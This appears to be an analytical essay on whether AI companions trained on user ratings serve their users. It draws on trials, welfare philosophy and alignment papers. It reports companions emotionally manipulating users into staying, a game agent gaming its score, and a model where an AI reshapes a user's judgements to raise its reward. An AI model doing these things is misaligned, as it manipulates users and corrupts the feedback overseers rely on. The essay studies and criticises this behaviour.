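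The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people said they spent with AI each day, though it was larger for those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer. If more hours with a chatbot made people lonelier, as a causal reading of the MIT correlation implies, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The time estimates were probably rough, so this doesn't refute the causal reading, but it makes it look more likely that loneliness leads people to use chatbots more.

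The trial also provides some evidence about compulsion, although Zhao and colleagues didn't design it for that. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who completed the final survey, 214 (81%) finished the two weeks without a known lapse. Most ordinary users can evidently stop for that long when somebody blocks the websites and pays them $80. People with addictions also respond to money, so this doesn't prove that none of the participants had a problem. And everyone in the trial had agreed beforehand to abstain for $40 a week, which would have excluded anyone who couldn't face giving up AI for that amount.

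The loss that Zhao and colleagues found can occur without compulsion. A person could rate every ChatGPT answer highly, stop whenever they liked, and still see slightly less of other people.

### Companions and loneliness

Evidence about companions is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2026 paper by the Harvard researcher Julian De Freitas and co-authors. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (Eom and Renner, 2026) mentions several studies in which people felt less isolated after sustained use, especially if they had few social contacts or were socially anxious. One of the 20 users Eom and Renner interviewed said that AI "could pull me out of dark spaces that nothing else could".

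Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart. They found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people partly explained the link. The result was similar with or without the 108 people who had given up chatbots by the second survey. But most of the original participants had dropped out by then, and the researchers did not assign anyone to keep using chatbots or to stop. People whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may have both withdrawn from friends and kept using the companion.

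An AI companion may relieve someone's loneliness on a given night and also make them less likely to call a friend next month. Much depends on what the conversation replaces. Someone who would otherwise have sat alone gives up little by talking to a companion, but someone who turns down an invitation to do so gives up a good deal more. An average across both kinds of user would not describe either very well.

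### When a companion won't say goodbye

Some of the difficulty in stopping may be deliberate. According to Harvard's account of De Freitas's work, an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them emotionally manipulate users who are about to end a conversation. A companion may make the user feel guilty for leaving, or suggest that they aren't free to go. Similarly, Character.AI warns users who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together," according to a University of British Columbia article that quotes the pop-up message.

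A guilt-inducing reply arrives just when the user has decided to leave. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, this is the point after which staying makes the user worse off. A company that measures session length would still count the extra minutes as a success.

Training on user approval may discourage some of the manipulative tactics that training on engagement would encourage, because people who feel manipulated can say so in their ratings. When Meta trained a model on heart reactions, the model ended conversations more often, presumably because users liked its goodbyes. But this advantage depends on users noticing the manipulation and minding it, and a lonely user may instead be touched by a companion's message asking them to stay.

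The audit shows that the platforms use these tactics, but not that the tactics cause compulsive use. A tactic could keep someone talking for another ten minutes without leaving them unable to quit for a year. To find out whether the tactics cause compulsive use, researchers would have to assign users to companions with and without them, follow the users for months, and measure both time spent and failed attempts to stop.

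### How chatbots differ from games

A multiplayer game can bring a player back through friends, rewards and competition, but its story is much the same for everyone. A companion replies to what each user has just said and builds up a history with them. Eom and Renner contrast this with attachment to a celebrity or a fictional character, who can't respond to an individual admirer. This adaptation could make a companion harder to leave than a game, but also more useful to someone in distress. It could also make findings about the average user less informative, because each user in effect has a different product. In the interviews, some people's use intensified, some kept it steady and others drifted away.

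Failed attempts to cut down are the most important sign of compulsion, but they are harder to interpret for chatbots because people also use them for work. Playing a game less is usually within the player's control, while an office worker who resolves to use ChatGPT less may fail because of a deadline, or because everyone else on the team uses it. If they failed, both would agree that they had tried to cut down without success. Quitting is also harder to define. A former player can delete the game, but someone who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning may need it for work at nine, much as a person who binges on food still has to eat.

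Finally, a chatbot can discuss its own use with the user. Many games remind players to take a break, but they can't discuss why the player wants to stop. If user (b) types "I should have been asleep two hours ago", the companion could agree, say a short goodnight and bring up the remark the next evening. Companion platforms exploit the ability to respond to a goodbye to keep users talking, but a developer could use it to help them leave. The Claude conversations in which people worried about reaching their message limit show that users do sometimes reveal their dependence to the model. A trial would be needed to find out whether a well-timed remark would help them stop.

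### Which of the four users exist

People like user (a) almost certainly exist, but three hours a night is unusual. The MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?* surveyed 404 regular users of AI companions. Only 15% used them every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. So at most a small minority of regular users talk for as long as any of the first three users does.

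User (b) exists too. People on Reddit and in ITAA meetings describe repeatedly failing to stop, and they are unlikely to all be mistaken. How common such users are is mostly guesswork. The 5–10% from online panels is probably too high, because of how the items are worded and because questionnaires produce many false positives when a problem is rare. A rate of a few in a hundred among regular companion users would fit the survey of session lengths. The rate should be much lower among people who mainly ask ChatGPT for help with writing and information. If it were one in a thousand, a trial the size of Zhao and colleagues' would probably include one such person or none, but a company with 100 million users would have 100,000 of them.

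User (c) is the hardest to find, because someone who doesn't want to stop doesn't join a support group or report a failed attempt to quit. This user would probably also refuse $40 a week to abstain. The Reddit users who preferred their invented worlds to their own lives come closest, although many people who post about addiction are unhappy about it.

The evidence for user (d) is only indirect. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, but people stop for many reasons, and boredom is a more common one than regret. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of former users, a year after they stopped, whether they wish they had spent the time differently.

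## What is good for the user, and who decides

User (c) accepts the damage to work and sleep. A critic who still thinks the evenings are bad for user (c) needs an account of what makes a life go well other than user (c)'s own opinion of it. Philosophers have offered three main kinds of account, which Parfit (1984) compares in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Hedonists think the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire theorists think it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. Objective-list theorists think certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them.

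Premise 2 is that when people use AI for leisure, what is good for them is what they enjoy. This looks like hedonism applied to entertainment, so hedonists seem the most likely to accept it.

### Enjoyment over a whole life

They would accept it only if "what they enjoy" covers a whole life. Suppose an evening with the companion lasts *h* hours and brings *e* points of enjoyment an hour, that the user would otherwise have had *w* points an hour, and that the evening later costs *L* points through tiredness or trouble at work. The evening then changes the user's lifetime enjoyment by

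$$h\,(e - w) - L$$

In the earlier example, *e* was 9, *w* was 6 and *L* was 14, so three hours left user (b) 5 points worse off. User (a), who loses no sleep, gains 9 points from the same evening. If user (b) had stopped after an hour and slept properly, they would have gained 3 points. All three evenings could get a rating of 9. A hedonist would want the companion to say goodnight to user (b) after the first hour, but a system that maximised session ratings would have no reason to do so.

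The argument for ratings thus depends on an ambiguity. If "what they enjoy" means pleasure during a session, hedonists reject premise 2. If it means enjoyment over a whole life, they accept premise 2, but premise 3 fails because session ratings don't track lifetime enjoyment.

But hedonism doesn't automatically support user (b)'s wish to stop. If the next day's tiredness took away only 6 points, the evening would leave user (b) 3 points better off, and a strict hedonist would have to say that the attempts to quit were a mistake. The misery of failing to quit would count too, but that might be a reason to give up trying.

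Hedonists also disagree about what they are adding up. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, distinguishes pleasure, a sensation, from enjoyment, a response to a whole situation in light of everything the person cares about. A person can have one without the other. Sumner recalls his leg muscles hurting badly after his first marathon, and says he would have felt cheated without the pain. Conversely, user (b) might find the conversation pleasant but not enjoy being awake at two in the morning, and then the 9 would measure the wrong thing even for a single night.

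Parfit describes a version of hedonism in which the better of two experiences is the one the person prefers, knowing both. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this view, user (b) could truthfully say that a dull evening with a clear head was the better experience, even if it was less pleasant.

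### The experience machine

Many philosophers reject hedonism because of a thought experiment. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a machine that stimulates the brain of someone floating in a tank, so that they seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. People choose their experiences in advance and, once inside, believe that everything is real. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in the tank is brave or kind. Many people also want contact with a reality that humans did not make. If so, how a life feels from the inside can't be all that matters.

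The main reply is that people refuse because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84% preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard had earlier reversed the case by asking people to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along. Only 3 of 24 wanted to leave if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with half if they were really a millionaire in Monaco.

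But as Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, this reversal only moves the bias to the other side, since the machine is now the status quo. Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality and had been much happier in the machine. Rowland gave 81 people a similar story in which Boris would be equally happy either way.

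| Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine, or stay in reality | 84% |
| Stay in a machine, or leave for prison | 13% |
| Stay in a machine, or leave for a millionaire's life | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | about 45% |
| Boris, equally happy in both | 90% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. This is a flaw, but it may not undermine the result. Rowland asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. People may also have chosen the real life because it does more for others, although Rowland told them to ignore everyone but Boris.

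Together, the results suggest that most people care about both happiness and reality, and will give up some of one to get more of the other. They don't prove that reality is good for people, because a majority can be wrong, but it would be odd for so many people to value something that had no value. However, De Brigard (2025) argues in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* that psychological biases may explain the reluctance to plug in, and discusses the virtual world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

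Spending an evening with a companion is very different from living in the experience machine. Nozick thought the machine's pleasures could be "quite acceptable in limited doses", and Sumner considers it excessively puritanical to claim that an evening of illusion must always be worse than one of reality. User (a) also knows that the companion is software, just as a reader knows that a novel is fiction. The experience machine becomes relevant when the pleasure depends on a false belief. Sumner quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who would rather have people's authentic reactions, even bitter ones, than be surrounded by actors giving him "sweet simulacra of love and affection". A user who is comforted because they believe the companion loves them is unknowingly in the situation Griffin wants to avoid.

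The thought experiment has little bearing on compulsion, though. Nobody in the tank is trying to get out.

### A drug that never runs out

Desire theorists can easily explain why people refuse the machine, since most people want to live in the real world and plugging in would frustrate that desire. They have difficulty deciding which desires count. Parfit rejects the view that all of them do. If he meets a stranger with a fatal disease, hopes the stranger will be cured and never hears of them again, it's implausible that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. He therefore considers only people's desires about their own lives.

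Even these can lead to strange results if we just add them up. Parfit imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. From then on, the person will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it isn't fulfilled within an hour. That will never happen, because Parfit will provide ample supplies. The injections bring no pleasure, and the rest of the person's life goes on as before.

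Almost anybody would refuse. But suppose that the desire for the drug has a strength of 10 each morning, and that the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 each day. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires and subtracts unfulfilled ones, which Parfit calls *summative*, gives a yearly total of

$$365 \times 10 - 365 \times 3 = 2{,}555$$

On this view, Parfit has done the person a large favour, which Parfit himself finds implausible. The case is powerful because it involves no pleasure or pain, only a strong desire and its fulfilment, and most of us can't see what good that does anyone.

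A summative theorist might propose ignoring any desire the person would rather not have. Parfit answers that someone in agony wants the agony to stop and would rather not have that desire either, so the proposal would imply that great pain isn't bad for people. He prefers *global* theories, which consider only what people want for their life as a whole, or a substantial part of it. The person would rather not become an addict and, once addicted, would rather be cured. Global theorists ignore the morning cravings because the person already took them into account when forming that preference.

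The same choice arises for a company that measures its success by how often it gives people what they want at the moment. A notification at eleven at night may create a desire to talk that wasn't there at five to eleven, and opening the app fulfils it. A summative theorist has to count this as a gain. A global theorist asks whether the user wants a life in which this happens every night. User (b) doesn't, and has shown it by repeatedly trying to stop. (The companion does differ from Parfit's drug in one way that favours the company, because the conversations may be very pleasant.)

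User (c)'s judgment seems more reliable, since they are content with both the evenings and what they gave up for them, but Parfit also shows why being glad of a choice doesn't make it the best one. Suppose he stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He might never have regretted going to the party either. If lack of regret proved that a choice was best, each evening would have been better than the other. Parfit instead compares how strongly he would have preferred each evening if he had chosen it. For user (c), this means asking how glad they would have been of a year with more sleep and a career that was going well. They might have been mildly content with it or overjoyed. Neither user (c) nor the company knows, because user (c) never lived that year.

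### Goods on a list

Objective-list theorists don't need to know what user (c) would have preferred. Parfit suggests, for example, that knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent might be good for people, and that being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty might be bad for them. If user (c) has missed out on a career or the chance to develop a talent because of the evenings, then on this view they have lost something good, whatever they think about it.

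One reason to believe in such a list is that people's preferences can be bizarre even when they know all the facts. Parfit borrows from John Rawls the example of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns, although he knows he could make great progress in useful mathematics. If preferences determine what is good for him, counting grass could be the best life for him. Another example is someone who would most like to cause as much pain as possible without being caught. A second reason is that desire theories seem to get the explanation backwards. They imply that deception is bad for people because they don't want to be deceived, while most people would say that they don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

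The obvious objection is that whoever draws up the list overrides the person whose life it is. Somebody has to decide that mathematics belongs on the list and lawns don't, and the people who write about this question tend to be academics. A sceptic would say that the man with the lawns has found a harmless pursuit he loves, and that the philosopher's distaste for it is no evidence that the man is missing anything. User (c) could say the same about a long and intricate story written with a companion.

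Parfit ends with a compromise that answers part of this complaint. Perhaps knowledge or love has little value for someone who takes no pleasure in it, and pleasure has no value when its object is worthless, so what is good for people is to enjoy things worth enjoying. On this view, removing the companion and prescribing evening classes wouldn't be enough to improve user (c)'s life, because joyless study would do user (c) little good. But the view also implies that user (c)'s contentment isn't enough, because the conversations must be worth enjoying. Some may be, since people who practise a language or write fiction with a chatbot are using their abilities.

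Some AI companions send messages meant to make users feel guilty about leaving. An objective-list theorist who counts manipulation as bad for people would consider such a message bad for the user, even if it works so well that the user is touched by it.

### The willing addict

Addiction raises the question of when a desire is really a person's own, which the three kinds of theory don't directly address. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting to have, and to act on, a certain desire. A man may want a drug and also want that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves a person to act their *will*, and used *second-order volition* for a desire about what one's will should be.

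He described three people with the same irresistible addiction:

- The *unwilling addict* hates the addiction, tries everything to overcome it, and always fails.
- The *wanton addict* follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.
- The *willing addict* is delighted to be addicted and, if the craving began to fade, would take steps to renew it.

The unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will, because he has sided with his desire to abstain. The willing addict couldn't stop either, so his will isn't free. But according to Frankfurt, he still takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on.

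User (b) is much like the unwilling addict, although an urge to open an app is probably not irresistible. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt's example, says that the unwilling addict suffers from an internal unfreedom that is bad from his own point of view. Someone who tries to help user (b) is therefore applying user (b)'s own standard. User (c) could be either of the other two addicts, depending on whether user (c) would try to restore the pull of the companion if it weakened or would just drift off to something else. A satisfaction rating doesn't show whether a person has thought about the evenings and chosen them or has never considered the matter.

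Second-order volitions are only more desires, so why should they have this authority? Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, describes how the philosopher Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975. Frankfurt had said that a person's decisive commitment settles what the person really wants, and Watson replied that it was arbitrary to stop there. Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure". In *Free Agency*, Watson suggested distinguishing what people desire from what they value. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. If user (b) sees nothing good in a third hour with the companion but stays for it anyway, the desire to stay represents user (b) no better than the squash player's urge represents him.

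### Being satisfied with one's life

In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Sumner sets out a theory that leaves people in charge of judging their own lives without accepting every judgement they make. Petersen (2008) quotes the book at length in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*. On this view, a life goes well for someone when they are satisfied with it and their satisfaction is authentic, which means it must be informed and autonomous.

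The information requirement deals with people like the deceived businessman, a standard example in this debate. He dies believing that his family loves him and that his company is thriving, but his wife has cheated on him and his business partner has been embezzling from the company. Hedonists have to say that his life went very well. Sumner doesn't accept the businessman's verdict on his life, because it wasn't about the life he really had. In Sumner's view, a person is well enough informed when no further information would change their verdict.

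The autonomy requirement deals with people who have learned to expect little. Sumner mentions the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who may report being satisfied because exploitation or indoctrination has lowered their standards. Such people may know all the facts, but they "have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all".

Sumner's theory is demanding for a company that relies on session ratings, because it gives authority to a person's considered view of their life, and a 9 for tonight's chat is hardly evidence of that view. But if user (c) knows what they give up for these evenings, has formed their own values and is still satisfied, the theory leaves outsiders no grounds for saying that user (c) is badly off.

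User (d) is a harder case for Sumner. If the businessman learns the truth, he may decide that his life was a farce or that it was great anyway, and Sumner thinks neither verdict is more correct than the other. By the same reasoning, user (d) can decide that the year went badly. But Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't make clear which of several informed judgements should prevail. If user (d) regrets the evenings after one year and remembers them fondly after five, the theory gives no reason to favour either judgement.

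Petersen also gives a counterexample to the information requirement. A man points a toy gun at you, and you believe it's real. He counts to ten while you wait to die, then walks away. Since your terror rested on a false belief, Sumner's theory seems to imply that you weren't badly off while he was counting, which is hard to believe. Facts seem to matter a good deal to whether a life went well overall, and much less to whether a given ten seconds were awful. Similarly, a lonely person who mistakenly thinks the companion cares may have a better evening because of it, even if the mistake makes the year worse.

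### When the system shaped the satisfaction

So far we have taken the user's tastes as given, but a companion that talks to someone for three hours a night may help form them. Suppose that user (c) once minded losing sleep but stopped minding after months of conversation with a companion that never disagreed. Should their contentment still count when we judge whether the companion is good for them?

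A hedonist would say that user (c)'s enjoyment of the companion counts, because a pleasure is just as pleasant wherever it came from. But if the companion has made friends seem dull by comparison, user (c) may now have less enjoyment available outside the app, and a hedonist would count that loss too.

Summative desire theories have a serious flaw here. If fulfilled desires are all that matter, a system can do people good by giving them strong desires that it can easily satisfy, as Parfit's supplier of drugs does. Global theories offer some protection because they also count what user (c) would have preferred without the companion. But if user (c) would strongly prefer whichever life they had, with the companion or without it, a global theory may not determine which life is better.

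Objective-list theorists can treat the manipulation itself as a harm. Frankfurt draws a different conclusion in a footnote, where he supposes that someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. He thinks that both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, like two people who simultaneously flick separate switches, either of which would have turned on the light. So if a company cultivated user (c)'s habit, it couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that user (c) is happy with the habit, and user (c) couldn't disown the habit by blaming the company.

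Sumner's theory deals most directly with where satisfaction comes from, but Petersen notes that Sumner doesn't say exactly what autonomy requires. That leaves unsettled the cases that matter most for chatbots. Nobody forms their values alone, and a child who learns to love the piano from a persistent teacher has not been indoctrinated. One could tell user (c) how the company trained the companion and which habits it learned because they raised ratings, then see whether user (c) still approved of the evenings. This would be a good test of whether the satisfaction was informed, but a weaker test of autonomy, because user (c) would be judging by standards that the companion may have helped to set.

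### The case for leaving people alone

There is a strong tradition of distrusting anyone who claims to know what is good for other adults, and John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is its classic statement. Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good is a reason to argue or even plead with them, but not to force them. He thought that adults usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, and that when the public interferes in purely personal matters, it tends to interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. He also thought that people differ in what suits them and can only find out by trying different ways of living.

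Many people we admire would get alarming scores on a screening questionnaire. Some novelists and mountaineers neglect their families, people training for a marathon get up at five and injure themselves, and parents of newborns lose more sleep than user (c) does. They are rarely called disordered, because others recognise what they get in return. Somebody who has never been moved by a conversation with a chatbot may see only the harm to user (c) and miss what the user gets from it.

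Experts have a poor record here too. In the eighteenth century, German critics warned of a "reading mania" among avid novel readers, and the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. In both cases, respectable people mistook a pleasure they didn't share for a sickness. Critics of the gaming diagnosis feared a moral panic, which would be a milder example of the same mistake.

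A company that decides what is good for its users sees little besides their conversations, so it can't easily distinguish a user who is ruining a career from one who has just retired. It also has a commercial interest in what it decides. Even a well-informed and benevolent company might face Griffin's objection. He says that if a "personal despot" could arrange better experiences for him than he could for himself, he would still want to be his own master, at least unless the despot's record was much better than his own.

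These arguments make a strong case against forcing user (c) to stop, but they are a weaker defence of premise 2. Mill's principle concerns what others may do to people, and people can be entitled to make a choice that is bad for them. A friend may believe both that user (c) is wasting a decade and that nobody has the right to take the phone away. The claim that contented adults are usually right about their own lives does support premise 2. That presumption is sensible, but it is weakest when a product has influenced the person's judgement every night and its maker profits from the person's contentment.

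It also matters that a company can't avoid influencing its users. It has to decide whether the companion pleads with them to stay, and no choice on that point leaves them exactly as they would have been. A company that removes the pleading compels nobody, so Mill's principle gives it no reason to keep it. (Mill in any case applied the principle only to adults, and some users of companions are children.)

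### Limits people set for themselves

If user (b) asks the companion to stop at eleven and it does, nobody has overruled user (b), because user (b) chose the limit. Most participants in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues kept limits of this kind. By contrast, a curfew that a government or company imposes on everyone restricts user (a), who has no problem, and user (c), who has never asked for help.

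At eleven, user (b) wants another hour and says so. This is difficult because the same adult set the limit and now wants to break it. Parfit's reasoning supports the earlier decision, since a preference about how one's evenings go overall already accounts for the nightly temptation. Frankfurt's reasoning supports it too, as long as user (b) still wants to act on the desire for sleep.

But the earlier decision isn't always wiser. Someone may set a ten-minute limit in a moment of guilt or because a partner insisted, which makes it self-imposed only in name. People also change their minds for good reasons. Letting users relax a limit from the following day handles most of these cases, because by then an urge has usually passed but a considered change of mind remains. Mill gives another reason to let users undo their limits. He denied that people could validly sell themselves into slavery, since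 they would be using their freedom to give it up altogether.

User (c) hasn't set a limit that others could help them keep. Others can give user (c) information or ask how things are going at work, and Mill would encourage them to. Anything more forceful would need a justification that doesn't rely on user (c)'s own wishes.

### How the theories judge the four users

The table shows whether the evenings are good for each user according to each theory, assuming that the ratings are honest.

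| Theory | User (a) | User (b) | User (c) | User (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Yes, unless something more enjoyable was available | No, if the later losses exceed the pleasure | Depends on the same sum as for (b) | Probably, less the pain of the regret |
| Desires, added up | Yes | Possibly, if the nightly urges are strong enough | Yes | Probably |
| Desires about life as a whole | Yes | No | Yes, unless (c) would have preferred another life more strongly | Depends on whether the earlier or the later preference counts for more |
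| Objective list | Yes, if the rest of life contains enough of what is on the list | No, if the damage is serious | No, if the damage is serious | Depends on what the evenings displaced |
| Sumner's authentic satisfaction | Yes | No, if (b) is dissatisfied with life because of them | Yes, if informed and autonomous | No, if the regret is informed and autonomous |

Critics have no grounds for objecting in the case of user (a). Even an objective-list theorist, who might think the time would be better spent on something like learning Greek, has to admit that the user's work and friendships are going well.

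User (b) is the easiest case against premise 2. The evenings may be as enjoyable as the ratings suggest, but most of the theories imply that they are bad for user (b), and a critic can reach that conclusion from user (b)'s own view of them. The main exception is the theory that adds up desires, which has the same problem with Parfit's drug example. A hedonist could also disagree if the conversations were delightful and did little damage, but the description of user (b) makes that unlikely.

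User (d)'s regret matters much more on some theories than on others. To a hedonist, it is one more unpleasant experience, which a year of real pleasure can easily outweigh. Sumner would let user (d) judge the year a failure. Neither view explains why a person's opinion at one time should bind them at another. User (d) may have learned something during the year, or may simply be in a gloomier mood.

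The theories disagree most about user (c). An objective-list theorist can say that user (c) is badly off and mistaken about it. Sumner would accept user (c)'s own verdict if it is informed and autonomous, and a global desire theorist would accept it unless user (c) would have preferred a different life. A hedonist would first want to add up how user (c) felt over several years of tired days, and might then agree with either side. Better measurement would help with some of this, for instance by showing how much the lost sleep affects user (c) or whether user (c) knows about it. But if user (c) turned out to be well informed, independent-minded and content with a damaged career, the theories would still disagree about whether a career matters to someone who doesn't miss it.

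## What an aligned system could aim at instead

Philosophers may never agree about user (c), but developers still have to choose a training target for the companion. Premise 1 of the argument offers a general answer, which is that a system is aligned with its user if it reliably gives the user what is good for them. But people also use "aligned" in other senses, and a companion would respond differently to user (b)'s request for another hour depending on which sense its developers chose.

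### Six things to align with

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets:

- Instructions: the AI does what the user tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what the user means.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the user's behaviour suggests they prefer.
- Informed preferences: it does what the user would want if they were rational and informed.
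- Interests: it does what is best for the user, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the user or society defines that.

Suppose user (b) tells the companion at noon to end the conversation at eleven that night, then at eleven asks for another hour.

| Target | What the companion should do at eleven |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Unclear, because the two instructions conflict |
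| Intentions | Stop, if user (b) made the noon request with this moment in mind |
| Revealed preferences | Continue, since user (b) nearly always stays |
| Informed preferences | Stop, if user (b) would choose sleep when thinking clearly |
| Interests | Stop, if the lost sleep does serious harm |
| Values | Depends on how user (b) or society weighs free choice against keeping to a plan |

A system that maximises ratings will do whatever earns the higher rating. It might stop at eleven if user (b) gives higher ratings to companions that keep their promises, but it would beg for another hour if that earned a higher rating. Ratings can be evidence about some of the six targets, but they aren't one of the targets themselves.

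Gabriel finds problems with every target. Gabriel argues that behaviour is a poor guide because many different sets of preferences could explain the same choices, and because people sometimes prefer what harms them, for reasons that include addiction and severe hyperbolic discounting (a strong present bias). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Aiming at informed preferences would help a user who has been misled about a business plan, but it does less for user (b), who already knows about the lost sleep. Even someone who is fully informed and reasons well about how to get what they want can want something that harms them.

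Premise 1 belongs with the interests target, which avoids this problem. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accept that health, education, relationships and autonomy are part of it. But that agreement may not settle much, because these goods can conflict. For example, protecting user (c)'s health could mean overriding their autonomy.

Premise 1 also has a gap. A companion could secretly make itself dull after eleven so that user (c) loses interest and goes to bed. On some theories of welfare this is good for user (c), but few people would call a system that manipulates its user aligned with that user. Gabriel prefers to aim at values, partly because a moral principle can combine a person's own direction with limits on harm. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel defines values too vaguely to put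 into practice, and proposes defining them as the criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else. A developer could then ask user (b) what matters to them in an evening, which is more useful than asking how much they liked the last one.

Premise 1 therefore needs the further condition that the system must serve the user by means the user could accept. The ratings argument still fails with this condition, and a system that maximises ratings can now fail in a second way, by using means the user could not accept.

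### Doing what it was trained to do

Engineers sometimes call a system aligned when it pursues the goal they trained it on. Gabriel describes an AI that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The training had produced a high score, but the developers had wanted the boat to finish.

A companion whose ratings keep rising has likewise done what its training rewarded and, if the company wanted high ratings, what the company wanted. Meta's team openly aimed to increase engagement with its AI characters, and most new versions did, so those models largely did what their developers intended. But this doesn't show that they served their users. A companion can keep user (b) up all night without malfunctioning, and in that case a company that looks only for malfunctions won't find anything to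 fix.

### The case against preferences

Several of Gabriel's targets are kinds of preference. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences of any kind are the wrong target for an AI that assists someone across much of their life. They don't object to using preferences for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality, so a single score can represent what they want.

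Such scores become a problem when developers use them more widely. An annotator who compares two replies typically judges how well each one follows the instructions, or how harmless it is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these *goodness-of-a-kind* judgements. A warm, witty reply at one in the morning can be excellent of its kind without being good for the person who reads it. Training a model on these judgements gives it no information about how that person would weigh a conversation against sleep, or a year of conversations against other ways of spending it.

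Preferences also change. When people change their minds because they have learned something, a developer can aim at what they would want once informed. This doesn't help when people's values drift, when they deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their later preferences are no better informed than their earlier ones. A developer could add up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but someone would have to decide how much each self counts.

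Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what the user wants or that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person choose without pretending to know the answer. It sometimes gives a person's values more weight than their immediate request, and it allows those values to change without manipulating them. Current training already works partly this way, since annotators often judge replies against criteria such as truthfulness. On this view, their judgments are evidence about the standard the AI should meet.

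A companion has a different role, with less settled standards. A good friend might stay up until three with someone in a crisis, and would be a worse friend if they left at eleven because of a rule. But a friend who saw the same person fail to get to bed every night for a month would stop suggesting one more story. By that standard, a message that makes the user feel guilty about leaving is a failure even if the user gives it a 9. A sceptic can reply that people want different things from their friends, and that an ideal written by a company is hardly better than users' own opinions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society would have to decide on the standards collectively, which is much harder than collecting ratings.

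### When the system can change its judge

If a developer distrusts a user's immediate rating and waits for a more considered opinion, the AI companion may influence that opinion in the meantime. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which the AI can change a person's *reward function*, the scores the person would give to each thing the AI does.

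In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. His scores depend on which state he is in:

| Bob's state | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the AI maximises the total of the scores that Bob gives at the time. Over *H* steps, leaving him alone earns 10*H*. Showing him conspiracies at every step costs 100 points at first and earns 100 at each later step, for a total of

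$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

With two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and influencing him scores 0. From three steps on, influencing him scores higher. The AI then scores highest by turning Bob into someone who approves of what it does, even though he strongly objected beforehand.

The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Who scores all three steps | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracies |
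|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |

Asking Bob at the end makes the problem worse. Influencing him would then score higher even over a single step, by 100 to 10, because the influence would already have changed him into someone who doesn't object. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as "carte blanche" for influence.

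Suppose the example involved late nights instead of conspiracies, and user (c) once minded losing sleep. If the company asks a year later whether the time was well spent, it rewards a companion that has talked user (c) out of minding. Surveys of regret and judgements of how well the product fits into someone's life have the same weakness. So does asking what a person would endorse on reflection, if they reflect after the companion has influenced them.

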